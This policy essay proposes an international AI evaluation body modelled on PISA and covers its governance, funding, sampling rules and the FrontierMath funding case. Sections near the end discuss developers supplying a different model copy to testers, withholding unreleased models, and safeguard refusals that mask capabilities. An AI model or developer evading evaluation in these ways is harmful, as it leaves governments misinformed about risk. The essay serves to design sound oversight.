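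Some institutions have kept equal votes despite unequal power. At CERN, the European physics laboratory, each member state has one vote, although richer members pay more. *An International Consortium for Evaluations of Societal-Scale Risks from Advanced AI* (Gruetzemacher, Chan and colleagues, 2023) reports that large contributors have occasionally tried to get their way, mostly without success. CERN's researchers also have their own governing body, with substantial control over daily operations. But CERN's members share a laboratory that each would struggle to build alone. An AI monitoring body would have much less to offer a country that already has the best models and its own institute to test them.

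A board of institutes would be easier to assemble, since the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science already exists. Its members take part through government bodies, so they are less independent than the IEA's universities. But they could follow the IEA in admitting any institution with the necessary expertise, which might bring in Chinese researchers without a treaty. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) identified the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology as one possible counterpart to the Western institutes. The board's findings would have scientific weight, but no government would have promised to accept them.

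Companies could also have seats beside the evaluators. Gruetzemacher and colleagues propose a consortium of AI developers and independent testers, though they doubt that both should have equal rights. Members without a conflict of interest could make decisions and write standards, while the others would be passive members. This gives companies a reason to cooperate without letting them judge their own models. Deciding who has a conflict would be hard, because many independent testers rely on developers for access to models and sometimes for income.

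### The published models

*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) sets out four possible institutions, two of which bear on monitoring. One is a commission of experts that would establish what scientists agree on, as the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change does. The other is a governance organisation that would set safety standards and perhaps check that countries follow them. Several of the researchers worked at Google DeepMind or OpenAI. They acknowledge that research on the risks of advanced AI was thin in 2023, unlike climate science, which is established enough to resist political pressure, and that a politically representative commission might therefore fail to agree on anything useful.

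Neither institution would necessarily run tests, though the consortium would assign evaluators to each new frontier model. Developers who choose their own testers can pick the least demanding, and testers who want more work have a reason to be lenient. Gruetzemacher and colleagues would have the consortium share out the evaluations among accredited organisations and set the prices. They also consider hiding the testers' identities from developers, but acknowledge that this may be unrealistic in such a small field. PISA partly avoids this conflict of interest by making its contractors answer to the OECD, so no ministry hires the people who judge its data.

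The most ambitious proposal, Belfield's International AI Agency, is based on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear facilities. It would grow in stages out of the network of national institutes. The institutes would test frontier models, develop common safeguards through international summits, begin to monitor compliance, and finally try out audits and inspections of data centres. Countries that refused would lose access to the most advanced AI chips. Belfield argues that inspection is feasible because frontier training needs huge, visible data centres and only five to ten companies can afford it. He accepts that this argument would be weaker if better algorithms, or training spread across many sites, made such data centres unnecessary.

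Events since 2024 have weakened the plan politically more than technically. The threat over chips depends on American export controls, and the American government now rejects global governance of AI. Inspectors can establish how much computing power a company used to train a model, but someone still has to test what the model can do. The early stages of the plan are useful without the later ones, and a monitoring body could begin with them.

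### Science and politics in the UN panel

The UN's scientific panel on AI, which reviews research and does no testing, shows how hard it is to give governments the right amount of influence. The panel's relationship with governments is quite different from the IPCC's, although Chatham House's *Can the UN's new AI governance efforts weather the AI race?* (2025) notes that both critics and supporters have called the panel an "IPCC for AI". In the IPCC, governments help choose the questions, comment on drafts and approve the summary line by line, while scientists control the underlying report. An IPCC assessment takes six to seven years.

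Tony Oweke, in *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, argues that such a body must balance political legitimacy with scientific credibility, because too much government involvement compromises the science and too little makes the body irrelevant to policymakers. Before joining the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, he represented 134 developing countries in the UN's negotiations on AI. Those countries wanted governments to give the UN panel some guidance and to have more say in nominating experts. Richer countries strongly opposed any channel for government influence. The resulting resolution was vague and left the panel to write its own rules of procedure, on matters such as conflicts of interest and how to approve a report.

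The UN AI panel's 40 members were chosen from more than 2,600 applicants and serve in a personal capacity, according to Digital Watch's *Independent UN AI panel formed to guide evidence-based global governance*. Oweke counts four whose main jobs are at large American technology companies, although governments widely agreed that the panel should be independent of such companies. Geographic balance helps the panel's standing, but Chatham House warns that members from poorer countries may find it hard to get to meetings in Geneva and New York.

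Before the panel existed, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) suggested a compromise in which an expert committee would draft the annual report and a separate advisory council could review it and add footnotes. Council members who disagreed could record their objections without blocking the report.

Oweke's balance is a good description of bodies that write reviews, where a government can contest every sentence. The problem is a little easier for bodies that measure. In PISA, governments argue about the method beforehand and the scores then follow from a calculation, which leaves governments much less to negotiate at the end. An AI monitoring body that worked this way could report far faster than the IPCC and would answer to governments more clearly than the UN panel does. But AI tests go out of date within months, and a board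 of governments could not approve every new one. It would have to approve the rules for adding, retiring and scoring tests, and trust specialists to apply them.

### A central body or a network

Konstantinos Komaitis (2026), in *AI Governance Needs an Internet-Style Network, Not a Global Overseer*, supports the leaders' September call for independent testing but doubts that a new institution is the way to get it. The internet has no single governing body, and separate organisations look after technical standards, addresses and domain names. After the Morris worm, a self-copying program, disrupted much of the internet in 1988, countries and companies set up their own incident-response teams, and from 1990 a forum called FIRST connected them. Komaitis wants institutes in many countries to test AI as a similar network, with shared standards, accreditation and controlled access to models. A researcher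 in Nairobi might notice risks involving language or public services that an evaluator in Silicon Valley would miss.

He is right that expertise has to come first. A central body without skilled national institutes would depend on the companies for its evidence. A network of institutes can grow without a treaty, and it has no single office that a powerful government could capture or defund. The UN panel could also draw on such a network. *AI Will Affect Everyone's Future. Its Governance Can't Belong to a Few*, published by Tech Policy Press, argues for strengthening the institutes and linking their work to other international efforts.

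The internet comparison is less convincing for testing. Incident-response teams help one another stop attackers who threaten them all, but AI evaluators need access from the companies they judge. A company dealing with ten separate institutes can choose to work with the most accommodating one. Komaitis himself notes that AI is far more concentrated than the internet was.

Education also offers direct evidence on whether separate national tests can be combined into an international measure. In the early 1990s, before PISA, an OECD group led by the United States surveyed members' existing national tests, hoping to build indicators from them. The tests differed so much in purpose, age group, subject and format that comparison looked extremely difficult, if not impossible, so the group used IEA data instead. PISA's rules still reflect that experience. According to its technical standards, the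 timetable, budget and number of countries "preclude the option of developing and monitoring local solutions" and harmonising them later.

AI evaluators have one advantage over those education officials, because two institutes can test the same model and compare their results, while two countries can't test the same students. Regular comparisons would expose careless testing and might gradually bring the institutes' methods together. A common scale would also require common questions. Someone would have to write those questions, keep them secret and decide what to do when two institutes disagreed, and any accreditation scheme would need a body to run it.

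The two proposals are therefore closer than Komaitis's title implies. PISA sets the framework, maintains the stock of questions and rules on the quality of the data centrally, while national centres do the fieldwork. An AI monitoring body could divide the work in the same way, with a small central staff and testing by national institutes. Washington might even accept this, since CAISI, the American institute, could go on testing American models itself. Other governments would have good reason to ask for an observer at those tests, like PISA's school monitors, who do not work for the country being tested.

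## Who pays, and what the funder can influence

Each PISA participant pays the OECD a fee towards shared tasks, such as writing questions and checking translations, and also pays to test its own students. In an AI monitoring body, national costs would be a smaller share of the total, because nobody would have to recruit schools or send staff to them. Most of the money would go on questions, specialists and computing, so it would matter more who provides the money and what they get in return.

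### Fees, tenders and fieldwork

A country joining PISA for the 2029 round pays the OECD €234,000 in three yearly instalments from 2027 to 2029. The adult test, PIAAC, costs newcomers €600,000 over five years, according to the OECD's *How to join PIAAC*. Countries outside the OECD that have shown they can meet PISA's standards may become Associates. Under the OECD's *Participation Plan* (2021), Associates pay by the same cost-sharing formula as OECD members. The formula combines a minimum contribution with a flexible component, according to the OECD's *Participation Plan* (2013). The flexible component presumably depends on the size of each country's economy, as members' contributions to the OECD's general budget do.

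Participants can also buy extra tests and questionnaires. The base fee for the 2029 financial literacy test is €50,000, and OECD members and Associates also pay a share of the development cost. The OECD's *PISA 2029 International Options* explains that most of an option's price goes to contractors, so each participant pays less when more sign up. This gives funders a modest influence over content, because a topic that only three or four governments want costs each of them more than one that many want.

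The second bill, for national fieldwork, can be far larger than the fee. US agencies must publish cost estimates when they ask for permission to survey the public. The National Center for Education Statistics (NCES), the federal agency that runs these tests in the United States, estimated in *Program for International Student Assessment 2025 (PISA 2025) Main Study* (2023) that PISA 2025 would cost the federal government $7,572,372 over three years.

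| Cost to the US government | Field trial, 2024 | Main study, 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| NCES salaries and expenses | $480,000 | $320,000 |
| Recruiting schools | $339,804 | $707,126 |
| Preparation, such as adapting questions and sampling | $256,864 | $227,277 |
| Data collection, scoring and coding | $1,232,124 | $3,141,546 |
| Reporting | none listed | $867,631 |
| Total | $2,308,792 | $5,263,580 |

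NCES expected to test about 8,570 students in the main study, so the total cost was roughly $880 per student. The field trial accounted for 30% of that total. Because participation was voluntary, NCES offered each school $250, its coordinator $200 and each student $25 (*Main Study Recruitment Materials*, 2023).

For TIMSS 2023, the National Center for Education Statistics' *Part A TIMSS2023 Field Test Data Collection Main Study Sampling and Recruitment* estimated contract costs of $9,809,064 over five years, including $4.6 million for data collection and $3.4 million for test materials. With about 20,000 students expected in the main study, the cost was closer to $490 per student, excluding the salaries of the center's staff. Neither estimate lists the international fee, so the United States probably spent more in both cases.

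The OECD chooses its international contractors by open tender, which should let it replace a poor one, but the field is small. ACER will help run the 2029 round too, and the translation firm cApStAn (2026) announced its tenth consecutive PISA contract in June. In 2025, Westat held contracts with both the OECD, for which it drew the international samples, and NCES, for which it ran the test in American schools. No fee formula prevents such overlap, which is a reason to publish a list of every contractor's clients.

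### Donors and poorer countries

A fee of €234,000 plus the cost of fieldwork is a lot for a poor country's education ministry. In the 2010s the OECD ran a pilot, PISA for Development, in which donors including the World Bank and national aid agencies helped pay for countries such as Cambodia, Ecuador, Guatemala, Paraguay, Senegal and Zambia to take part. The pilot reported results on the main PISA scale but added easier questions, because many students in poorer countries had scored below the lowest level PISA could describe in earlier rounds.

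Cambodia, Guatemala and Paraguay went on to take the main test in 2022. Ecuador and Zambia were among the new participants in 2025, according to Sawchuk's *Reading Ability Craters on PISA International Exam* (2026). The donors' money therefore improved the test by making it informative about students it had previously measured badly. A country may stop participating, however, when its donor stops paying.

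For AI, the equivalent would be funding for countries that have no frontier developer but whose people use the models. Donors could pay for questions in languages such as Khmer or Bemba, and for local specialists to mark the answers.

### When the largest payer cuts back

The IEA's early studies relied on a few funders. A grant from the US Office of Education paid for much of the international work on the 1964 mathematics survey, and two US agencies later paid much of the cost of coordinating the first TIMSS. Participants now pay fees, so the IEA depends less on any one government, but a rich country can still drop out quickly, as the United States has shown.

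In 2007 the United States decided to skip TIMSS Advanced, a study of students taking advanced mathematics and physics in their final year of secondary school. Taking part would have cost between $3 million and $10 million, Education Week (2007) reported, and NCES's funding had been flat since 2003. The agency's head also doubted that a study with so few countries would teach the United States much. Each country that leaves a small study for this reason strengthens the case for others to leave.

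By 2024, NCES's budget for statistics had lost a fifth of its 2010 purchasing power, according to the American Statistical Association's *The Nation's Data at Risk* (2025). NCES had already cancelled US participation in PIRLS, in the IEA's study of computer skills and in some grades of TIMSS.

In February 2025, the Trump administration cancelled many of NCES's contracts. Two research associations warned that this would prevent the agency from participating in international assessments, Education Week reported. On 11 March the Department of Education dismissed nearly all of the agency's staff. NCES had 102 employees in January and four in September, and the American Statistical Association says the dismissals left it with nobody who had expertise in its international studies. According to Higher Ed Dive, the department replied that contractors, rather than the people it had laid off, did the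 research for several major data collections.

The warning was wrong about PISA. American students took the 2025 test, and their results came out with everyone else's on 8 September 2026. Sawchuk reports that the United States had the widest reading gap between its strongest and weakest students of any participant. Linda McMahon, the education secretary, used the gap to argue for school choice, so the administration influenced how Americans heard the result but could not change the score.

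The position in late 2026 is mixed:

- **PIRLS 2026:** The United States is absent from the 63 participants in the IEA's *PIRLS 2026*.
- **TIMSS 2027:** It is on the list in the IEA's *TIMSS 2027*, but NCES skipped the field trial "to contain costs", according to the Federal Register (2025). NCES's *Trends in International Mathematics and Science Study (TIMSS 2027) Main Study* (2026) appears to put the federal cost at $6.8 million, 30% less than for 2023.
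- **PISA 2029:** In May 2026 NCES began looking for an American contractor, according to the U.S. Department of Education's *Program for International Student Assessment (PISA)* (2026). The planned contract lasts one year, with three optional years.

The president's 2027 budget request would keep only selected NCES data collections, according to AERA's *President's FY 2027 Budget Request Proposes Deep Cuts to Education Research*. *Education Data Collection Has Cratered Under Trump. Can It Be Rebuilt?* (Sparks, 2026) reports that the American Statistical Association judged in August that the agency was too unstable to adapt on its own.

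Contractors kept PISA going when the agency that had hired them collapsed, which is an argument for signing contracts early. But a government with four statisticians can't check a contractor's work properly. The agency had few staff even before the cuts, and 93% of its budget went to contractors. An AI institute that relied as heavily on outside testers could keep publishing scores after losing the staff who could spot a bad one.

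### What protects a programme from its largest payer

PISA's funding arrangements protect it in three ways. A formula sets the fees, so a government can't offer extra money in exchange for a more favourable test. Payments are spread over years, so the OECD can plan a round before it starts. They are also due before the results exist, so a government that dislikes its scores has already paid for them. The last instalment for PISA 2029 is due in 2029, for example, whereas the results of the 2025 round came out in September of the following year.

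The protections cover only the round in progress. A government can still refuse to join the next one, and the optional years in the American contract for 2029 show that a multi-year plan does little to bind a country that budgets annually. The formula also does not protect the host organisation. The reported American threat in the 1980s to stop supporting CERI gave the United States much more influence than the fee for one test would.

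The World Health Organization cut its planned budget for 2026 and 2027 by about a fifth after the United States, its largest funder, announced in January 2025 that it would withdraw.

### What AI evaluation costs

Published figures for AI testing are patchy, but they cover the main costs. The *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, by Kapoor and colleagues (2025), ran nine models on nine benchmarks of tasks such as programming and web navigation. Its 21,730 attempts cost about $40,000 in computing, or less than $2 each. Longer tasks cost far more, because an agent may work for hours and the tester pays for every word it reads and writes.

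Good questions are expensive too. The organisers of Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of 2,500 expert-level questions released in 2025, offered $500,000 in prizes to their writers. That year Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, offered mathematicians $7,500 for each problem that a leading model could not solve.

Specialist staff are probably the largest expense, and national institutes differ widely in ambition and budget. In 2025, the UK's AI Security Institute reported funding of £66 million a year, which also covers safeguards research and grants. Canada gave its institute C$50 million over five years. In 2024, Congress allotted the American institute that became CAISI up to $10 million, not much more than the federal cost of PISA 2025.

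These figures are enough for a rough annual budget. Suppose a monitoring body tests ten models every quarter on 1,000 tasks, with five attempts at each, for a total of 200,000 attempts a year. The estimate below allows ten times the leaderboard's cost per attempt, to cover longer tasks. It also includes giving the same tests to 1,000 people for comparison, at the American cost per PISA student. The number of staff and their average cost are assumptions.

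| Item | Working | Annual cost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Staff | 60 people at $250,000, including overheads | $15.0 million |
| Computing | 200,000 attempts at $18.40 | $3.7 million |
| New questions | 300 at $7,500 | $2.3 million |
| Human comparison | 1,000 people at $884 | $0.9 million |
| Total | | $21.8 million |

This estimate is about a quarter of the British institute's budget. The United States spent about $2.5 million a year on PISA 2025, and nine governments paying that much could fund the whole body. The estimate is probably too low for testing dangerous abilities, which requires secure laboratories, staff with security clearance and much longer tests. Skilled professionals would also charge more for their time than 15-year-olds. Even if the true figure were three times as high, money would be a smaller obstacle than access.

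Evaluators often get models free. METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models, says it takes no payment from AI companies for its evaluations, but has accepted free access and computing credits. In the budget above, free computing would save 17%. That isn't worth becoming dependent on developers, so a public body should pay the list price for released models. But only developers can provide unreleased models, or versions without the usual safeguards, so losing a developer's cooperation could do more harm than losing its funding.

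Outsiders also need to know about such relationships. In September 2023, Gruetzemacher and colleagues listed six outside evaluators of large-scale AI risks and had to enter "unknown" under partners for four.

### The FrontierMath case

In November 2024 Epoch AI published FrontierMath, a benchmark of difficult, unpublished mathematics problems written by more than 60 mathematicians. The best models solved fewer than 2% of them. On 20 December OpenAI announced that its new model, o3, had scored about 25%. The same day, Epoch added a line to its paper thanking OpenAI for supporting the benchmark. Earlier versions hadn't mentioned OpenAI.

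In January 2025 an anonymous post on the forum LessWrong pointed out that many of the mathematicians had not known about the funding. Tamay Besiroglu, then Epoch's associate director, replied that the contract had barred Epoch from disclosing the partnership until around o3's launch. He called the lack of openness a mistake and said Epoch should have negotiated harder for the right to tell its contributors. OpenAI had access to many of the problems and solutions, and had agreed only verbally not to train on them.

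Epoch gave a fuller account a few days later. OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems and owned them. Epoch was still completing a held-out set of 50 problems, for which OpenAI would receive the questions but not the solutions. So when OpenAI announced its 25% score, nobody outside the company could check it on problems whose solutions OpenAI had never seen.

In April Epoch tested the public release of o3, which scored about 10%. The gap between this score and OpenAI's December result is limited evidence of cheating, because the released model differed from the one OpenAI had tested, OpenAI may have let its model use more computing power, and Epoch had since changed the set of problems. No public evidence shows that OpenAI trained on FrontierMath.

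Epoch did change its practice. When it added a harder tier in 2025, again with OpenAI's money, it withheld the solutions to 20 of the 50 problems, and it now discloses OpenAI's funding and access alongside the benchmark. Outsiders can use the withheld set to check whether a model has learned the solutions it was shown, because such a model should do noticeably better on the problems with shared solutions than on the rest.

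OpenAI's funding gave it ownership of the problems, early access to the answers and a say over when the public learned of the deal. No government gets comparable rights from PISA. All participants see the questions because they need to translate them, but none owns them, and the reports name the people who advised on them. The OECD's 2025 volume records that two people from the LEGO Foundation commented on a draft framework. A monitoring body could take money from a developer on PISA's terms, but it should refuse any contract that gives a funder the answers or lets it delay disclosure of the deal.

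### Who could threaten to stop paying

State contributions are the most familiar model. The danger is that a formula based on the size of economies would make the United States and China the largest payers, and most of the companies being tested are theirs. A cap would help. The United Nations limits any member to 22% of its regular budget, and a much smaller body could set a lower limit. Middle-sized countries would then pay more than their share, but they may accept this because they have the most to gain from a measurement they could not make alone.

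A levy on developers would charge the companies whose products make the testing necessary. If the law set the rate, no company could cut its payment in response to a bad score, though it could still challenge how the fee was calculated. The European Commission already charges the largest online platforms a yearly fee for supervision, capped at 0.05% of their worldwide net income. Meta and TikTok sued, and in September 2025 an EU court annulled the decisions that set their fees, because the Commission had used the wrong kind of legal act to establish the calculation method.

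The larger problem is that an international body cannot tax. It would need the American government to collect the money from American companies, or the EU to collect it as a condition of selling in Europe. Without one of them, the levy would be voluntary, and any developer could stop paying at any time.

Philanthropy is the fastest source of money, and much of today's independent AI testing depends on it. Foundations have no AI models of their own to protect, but a few foundations interested in AI risk provide a large part of the money. One change of strategy could therefore close a programme, and companies could argue that the donors had paid for alarming results. Foundations are better suited to one-off costs, such as writing the first set of test questions or translating tests for poorer countries.

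States should therefore pay for the permanent staff and the regular tests, committing funds for several years at a time under a formula that caps each state's share. Governments willing to collect a levy could add one. With a cap of 10%, the largest payer in the budget above would contribute about $2.2 million a year. If it left, the body would lose roughly the cost of a year's new questions. A modest reserve could cover that loss while the other members agreed on new shares.

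## Which test-takers count, and who checks the sample

To appear in PISA's tables, a country must pay a fee and test students who represent its 15-year-olds. The OECD has detailed rules for choosing these students and for judging whether something went wrong. In 2025, six participants received a formal warning about their samples, and the OECD left the Spanish region of Catalonia out of its reports. An AI monitoring body could test every frontier model instead of a sample, but it would still need to decide which models count and what to do when a company withholds one.

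### Who counts as a 15-year-old

PISA's population is narrower than "15-year-olds" suggests. The OECD's *The PISA target population and the PISA samples* defines it as students who are between 15 years and 3 months and 16 years and 2 months old when testing begins and who attend an educational institution in grade 7 or higher. Students at any type of institution count, including those who study part-time. A country may shift the age window by a month, but it must stay 12 months long.

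PISA leaves out 15-year-olds who have left school. Where many leave early, the average score describes only those who stayed, who are probably the stronger students. The OECD publishes the proportion of 15-year-olds still enrolled, so readers can allow for this.

Some participants cover only part of their territory. The OECD's *Important note regarding countries participating in PISA 2025* explains that the Kurdistan Region of Iraq tested only public schools, and that Lebanon left out the two governorates most affected by conflict. Ukraine tested students in 17 of its 27 regions. China entered Beijing, Shanghai, Jiangsu and Zhejiang as a single participant, which had the highest science score, 597 points, 37 ahead of Singapore. All four are among the richest parts of the country, so the score is a poor guide to Chinese students in general. The OECD's tables call this participant "B-S-J-Z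 (China)", and newspapers that shorten the label to "China" imply a national result that the data can't support.

### Drawing the schools and the students

Sampling begins with a list of schools. *PISA 2025* (Dietrich and Klingsbjerg-Besrechel, 2026) describes how Denmark made its list. Statistics Denmark, the national statistics office, already had a register of every institution and its students. The samplers counted the students born in 2008 at each school in September 2023 to estimate how many students born in 2009 the school would have a year later. The list covered 2,390 schools and about 61,000 students.

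A contractor then draws schools at random, giving larger schools a better chance. Within each school, software picks a fixed number of students, normally 40 in England. Together, these steps give students in large and small schools about the same chance of selection. If a country has 600,000 eligible students and draws 200 schools, a school with 200 eligible students has a 1 in 15 chance of selection. Each of its students then has a 1 in 5 chance, which makes 1 in 75 overall. A school with 100 eligible students has a 1 in 30 chance, but each of its students then has a 2 in 5 chance, which is again 1 in 75.

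A country can test extra students from a group it wants to study, as Denmark did with students from ethnic minorities. Analysts then gave each of those students less weight so that the national average still reflected the population.

The OECD's technical standards limit a government's influence over how the sample is drawn. Schools must list all their eligible students, and normally only students selected by the software may take the test. A country may draw its own sample, but it must give the contractor enough data to check the work and pay any extra cost.

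### When schools and students decline

For each school in the sample, the contractor chooses two similar replacement schools in advance. At least 85% of schools must take part, counting replacements if necessary, and at least 80% of the sampled students in those schools must take part. If a third or fewer of a school's sampled students take the test, the school counts as a refusal and its data are dropped. A student counts as a participant after answering five test questions, or one question plus the questionnaire items on family background.

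In England, 78% of the schools originally sampled took part, and replacements raised the figure to 90%, according to the *PISA 2025 national report for England*. Denmark drew 441 schools, of which 38 had no eligible students and five were exempt. Of the remaining 398, 215 declined. A hundred replacement schools raised Denmark's weighted response rate from 46% to 76%, well short of the standard. In 2022, 90% of the schools in its original sample had agreed to take part.

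Replacement schools maintain the sample size, but the schools that declined may still differ from those that agreed. A country that misses the threshold therefore usually carries out a bias analysis, comparing the two groups on characteristics already on record. After New Zealand missed the participation standards in 2022, May's *PISA 2022* compared the demographic characteristics of the tested students with those of all the country's 15-year-olds. Denmark's analysis for 2025 found no statistically significant differences between schools that took part and schools that did not. England's found that the schools were highly representative, but that pupils who missed the test were slightly more likely to receive special educational needs support or to have been eligible for free school meals.

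These analyses can only use what someone has recorded. If a head teacher declined because the school was having a bad year, the comparison would probably miss it.

### How exclusions raise an average

The standards also let schools exempt students who can't reasonably take the test because of a lasting physical disability, a cognitive, behavioural or emotional disability, or a limited command of the test language after less than a year of teaching in it. Total exclusions must stay within 5% of the population. Of that, remote or very small schools can account for up to 0.5 percentage points, schools whose students would all be exempt for up to 2, and individual students in other schools for up to 2.5.

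The limit on exclusions matters because most excluded students would have scored below average. If a country excludes a share *e* of its students, its true average is (1 − *e*) × T + *e* × X, where T is the average of the tested students and X is the average the excluded students would have scored. The published average, T, is therefore too high by *e* × (T − X).

Nobody knows how far below the others the excluded students would have scored, because they didn't take the test, but Norway's figures allow a rough estimate. Norway excluded 10.4% of its eligible students in 2025, compared with 6.7% in 2015. Fredrik Jensen, who leads PISA in Norway, estimated that keeping to the 2015 rate would have lowered the results by about four points, according to The Northern Voices' *PISA 2025*. This implies that the additional excluded students would have scored about 100 points below the others. The table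 shows the effect of gaps of 100 and 50 points.

| Participant | Share excluded in 2025 | Overstatement, 50-point gap | Overstatement, 100-point gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A country at the limit | 5% | 2.5 points | 5 points |
| United Kingdom (without Scotland) | 7.6% | 3.8 points | 7.6 points |
| Denmark | 8.3% | 4.2 points | 8.3 points |
| Norway | 10.4% | 5.2 points | 10.4 points |
| Murcia (Spain) | 13% | 6.5 points | 13 points |
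| Catalonia (Spain) | 23.2% | 11.6 points | 23.2 points |

The OECD's *Student performance in PISA 2025* equates about 20 points with a year of schooling. With the larger gap, Norway's exclusions raise its average score by about half a year of schooling, and the 5% limit allows an error of a quarter of a year. Changes in the exclusion rate also distort trends. Norway excluded 7.3% of students in 2022, and if that rate had stayed the same, its 24-point fall in reading would probably have been about three points larger.

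A high exclusion rate can result partly from the test's design. Denmark excluded 11.6% of students from PISA in 2022, and half of those excluded had dyslexia. Many used electronic reading aids that did not work with the test, according to Ara's *The alteration of the PISA sample in Catalonia* (2026). For 2025, the Danish team encouraged more students with special needs to take a shorter, one-hour version, and exclusions for dyslexia fell.

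### Catalonia's missing students

Schools exempted 591 of the 2,545 students in Catalonia's 2025 sample. The reason they gave was cognitive, behavioural or emotional disability for 493, insufficient command of the language for 92 and physical disability for six.

Every earlier step had an outside check. Spain's education ministry supplied the lists, one OECD contractor drew 51 Catalan schools, and another company drew the students. But school staff decided on the exemptions around the time of the test, and nobody checked those decisions beforehand (Catalan News, *Incident in PISA tests mean Catalan results not comparable with other territories*, 2026). The ministry learned of the problem in March 2026, ten months after testing ended, and the Catalan government made it public in July.

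Catalonia's averages rose, as the formula predicts, from 477 to 502 in science, from 462 to 473 in reading and from 469 to 474 in mathematics, according to Catalan News' *PISA tests* (2026). If the region excluded about 4% of students in 2022, as Spain did, the extra exclusions would have added about 19 points, assuming a 100-point gap. The apparent gains in reading and mathematics would then really be losses.

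The OECD left Catalonia out of its international reports. Spain's national report listed Catalonia's scores separately from those of other regions and warned against comparing them. The OECD kept Murcia in the international reports but noted that Murcia's results might be too high. It had been more lenient in 2022 because of the pandemic, when it kept countries over the limit and added warnings.

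### Six warnings

In the final check, called adjudication, the OECD's technical advisers and sampling referee consider all the standards together and allow for events outside a national team's control, such as a strike. Their recommendations for 2025 left six participants with an asterisk in the tables: Albania, Canada, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway and the United States.

In the unusual American case, incomplete responses from schools left the OECD unable to rule out bias or tell whether it had raised or lowered the scores, Chalkbeat (2026) reported. This uncertainty adds to the ordinary margin of error, which covers chance in sampling and the imprecision of the test but not bias from schools that did not take part. That margin was already wide. The American science average of 502 was statistically indistinguishable from those of 13 other participants, whereas Switzerland's 501 was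 indistinguishable from only six.

More than 40% of the American students who took the test didn't fill in the questionnaire, and the Education Department acknowledged a month-long pause in PISA work in spring 2025. The OECD therefore could not break down the results by race or family poverty. Its standards require results to be flagged or left blank where questionnaire answers cover less than 75% of the population. In *PISA 2025 Insights and interpretations* (2026), the OECD asks for particular caution with questionnaire results from Albania and the United States. Flagging or omitting weak results lets readers use the test scores with care and ignore the parts that failed.

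Denmark's results carry no asterisk, although it missed the standard for school participation, exceeded the limit on exclusions and tested 5,098 students in the core subjects, short of the 6,300 in the standards. The United Kingdom's results have no asterisk either. Missing a standard therefore prompts an investigation rather than an automatic warning, and specialists judge whether the scores have suffered. Denmark's reassuring bias analysis probably helped, but it compared schools, so it could not show how the excluded students would have scored. By the calculation above, Denmark's exclusions raised its average by only about two points less than Norway's did, so Norway could reasonably ask why its results carry an asterisk and Denmark's do not.

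### Which AI systems to count

A student's eligibility for PISA depends on their birth date and school enrolment. An AI monitoring body would have no equally simple rule for choosing which systems to test, because developers sell models in several sizes and may update them without changing their names. Leading developers also have stronger models that they have not released.

Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, released together in November 2026, are a good example. Anthropic describes them as the same underlying model. Fable is generally available and has strong safeguards on cybersecurity and biology, while organisations working in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply to use Mythos. The two should do about equally well on a mathematics test. On a test of finding software vulnerabilities, Fable might refuse many questions, and its score would then measure Anthropic's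 safeguards more than the model's ability.

A government needs Fable's score to know what members of the public can do with the model, and Mythos's score to know what someone could do if they stole it or got round its safeguards. The monitoring body should test both and list them as two configurations of one model, so that Anthropic doesn't take two places in a ranking.

It should also report refusals separately. Marking a refusal as a wrong answer will understate what the model can do. Dropping the refused questions is no better, because the score would then depend on which questions were left, much as Catalonia's average depended on which students were left.

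A model's settings can also affect its score. Anthropic's announcement reports that Fable 5.2 scored 41.3% "at high effort" on a test made of real freelance projects. A customer who chose a cheaper setting might get worse work. A monitoring body could test each model at both the highest setting on sale and the default, if it set that rule in advance. It would also have to record the exact version, since a released model can differ from the one a company announced, as OpenAI's o3 did.

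Unreleased models are the hardest to include. The teenagers missing from PISA are probably weaker than those who take it, so the scores tend to be too high. The AI models missing from a survey of public products would be the strongest ones, so the survey would understate how far AI had advanced. Understating progress is the worse mistake for a body that is supposed to tell governments when a model crosses a danger threshold.

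The population of models to be tested should include those that a company's own staff use in their work, even if customers can't buy them. It would also need a size threshold to keep out thousands of minor systems. One option is the threshold in the EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, which presumes that a model may pose systemic risks if training it took more than 10²⁵ calculations. This rule is simple, but a model below the threshold can outperform one above it if its developer has better methods. The body could therefore also include any model that comes close to the current leaders on public benchmarks.

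Even with a good definition of which models count, the body would need a list of models to apply it to. Denmark could take its list of schools from a statistics office, but there is no equivalent register of AI models, and only the companies know what they run internally. The body would have to ask each developer for a full list and compare it with what the developer has made public. If a company announced a scientific result from an unreleased model that was not on its list, the body would know to ask why it was missing.

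Even if the body tests every model, companies shouldn't choose which copy of a model the evaluators see, just as ministries don't choose which schools are randomly drawn for PISA. Evaluators could buy access unannounced through ordinary customer accounts and give that copy some of the same questions as the copy the company supplied. If the scores differ by more than they normally vary between attempts, the company probably supplied something other than its product.

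### Access as a response rate

When a school declines to take part in PISA, a similar school can replace it. The remedies for schools don't work when an AI company refuses access, because no other model can substitute for the strongest one in the world.

A monitoring body could also have a high response rate and still be wrong about how far the best AI has come, the most important figure in its report. If it asked for ten models and got nine, its rate would be 90%, well above PISA's threshold for schools. But if the missing model was the most capable, weighting the other nine could not correct the figure. The body should name each missing model and not publish a response rate.

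In most of the world, access depends on the developer's consent, as it does for the British and American institutes. The main exception is the European Union. The Next Web reported in August 2026 that the European Commission can back its new powers over general-purpose models with fines of up to 3% of a provider's global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with annual sales of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million.

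These powers could be used to penalize a refusal, but they may be weakest for the models a monitoring body most needs to test. In October, The Next Web reported that some lawyers believe the Act's research exemption covers companies' in-house testing of models. If they are right, the law mainly covers released models, which evaluators can usually buy access to anyway, and the body would still need companies' consent to test the stronger models they keep in-house.

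A government could also block access, for example by barring foreigners from using a model on security grounds. PISA's adjudicators make allowances for events that a national team can't control, and it would be fair to say that the developer was not at fault. But the evidence would still be missing, so the gap in the results should be just as visible.

### Rules for refused and partial access

A monitoring body should settle its adjudication rules before any company has a score to defend. They could look like this:

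| What the body gets | What it publishes |
| --- | --- |
| The model with and without its safeguards, under the standard conditions | Scores with no warning |
| Only the public version | Scores for that version, with blanks for dangerous abilities that the safeguards hide |
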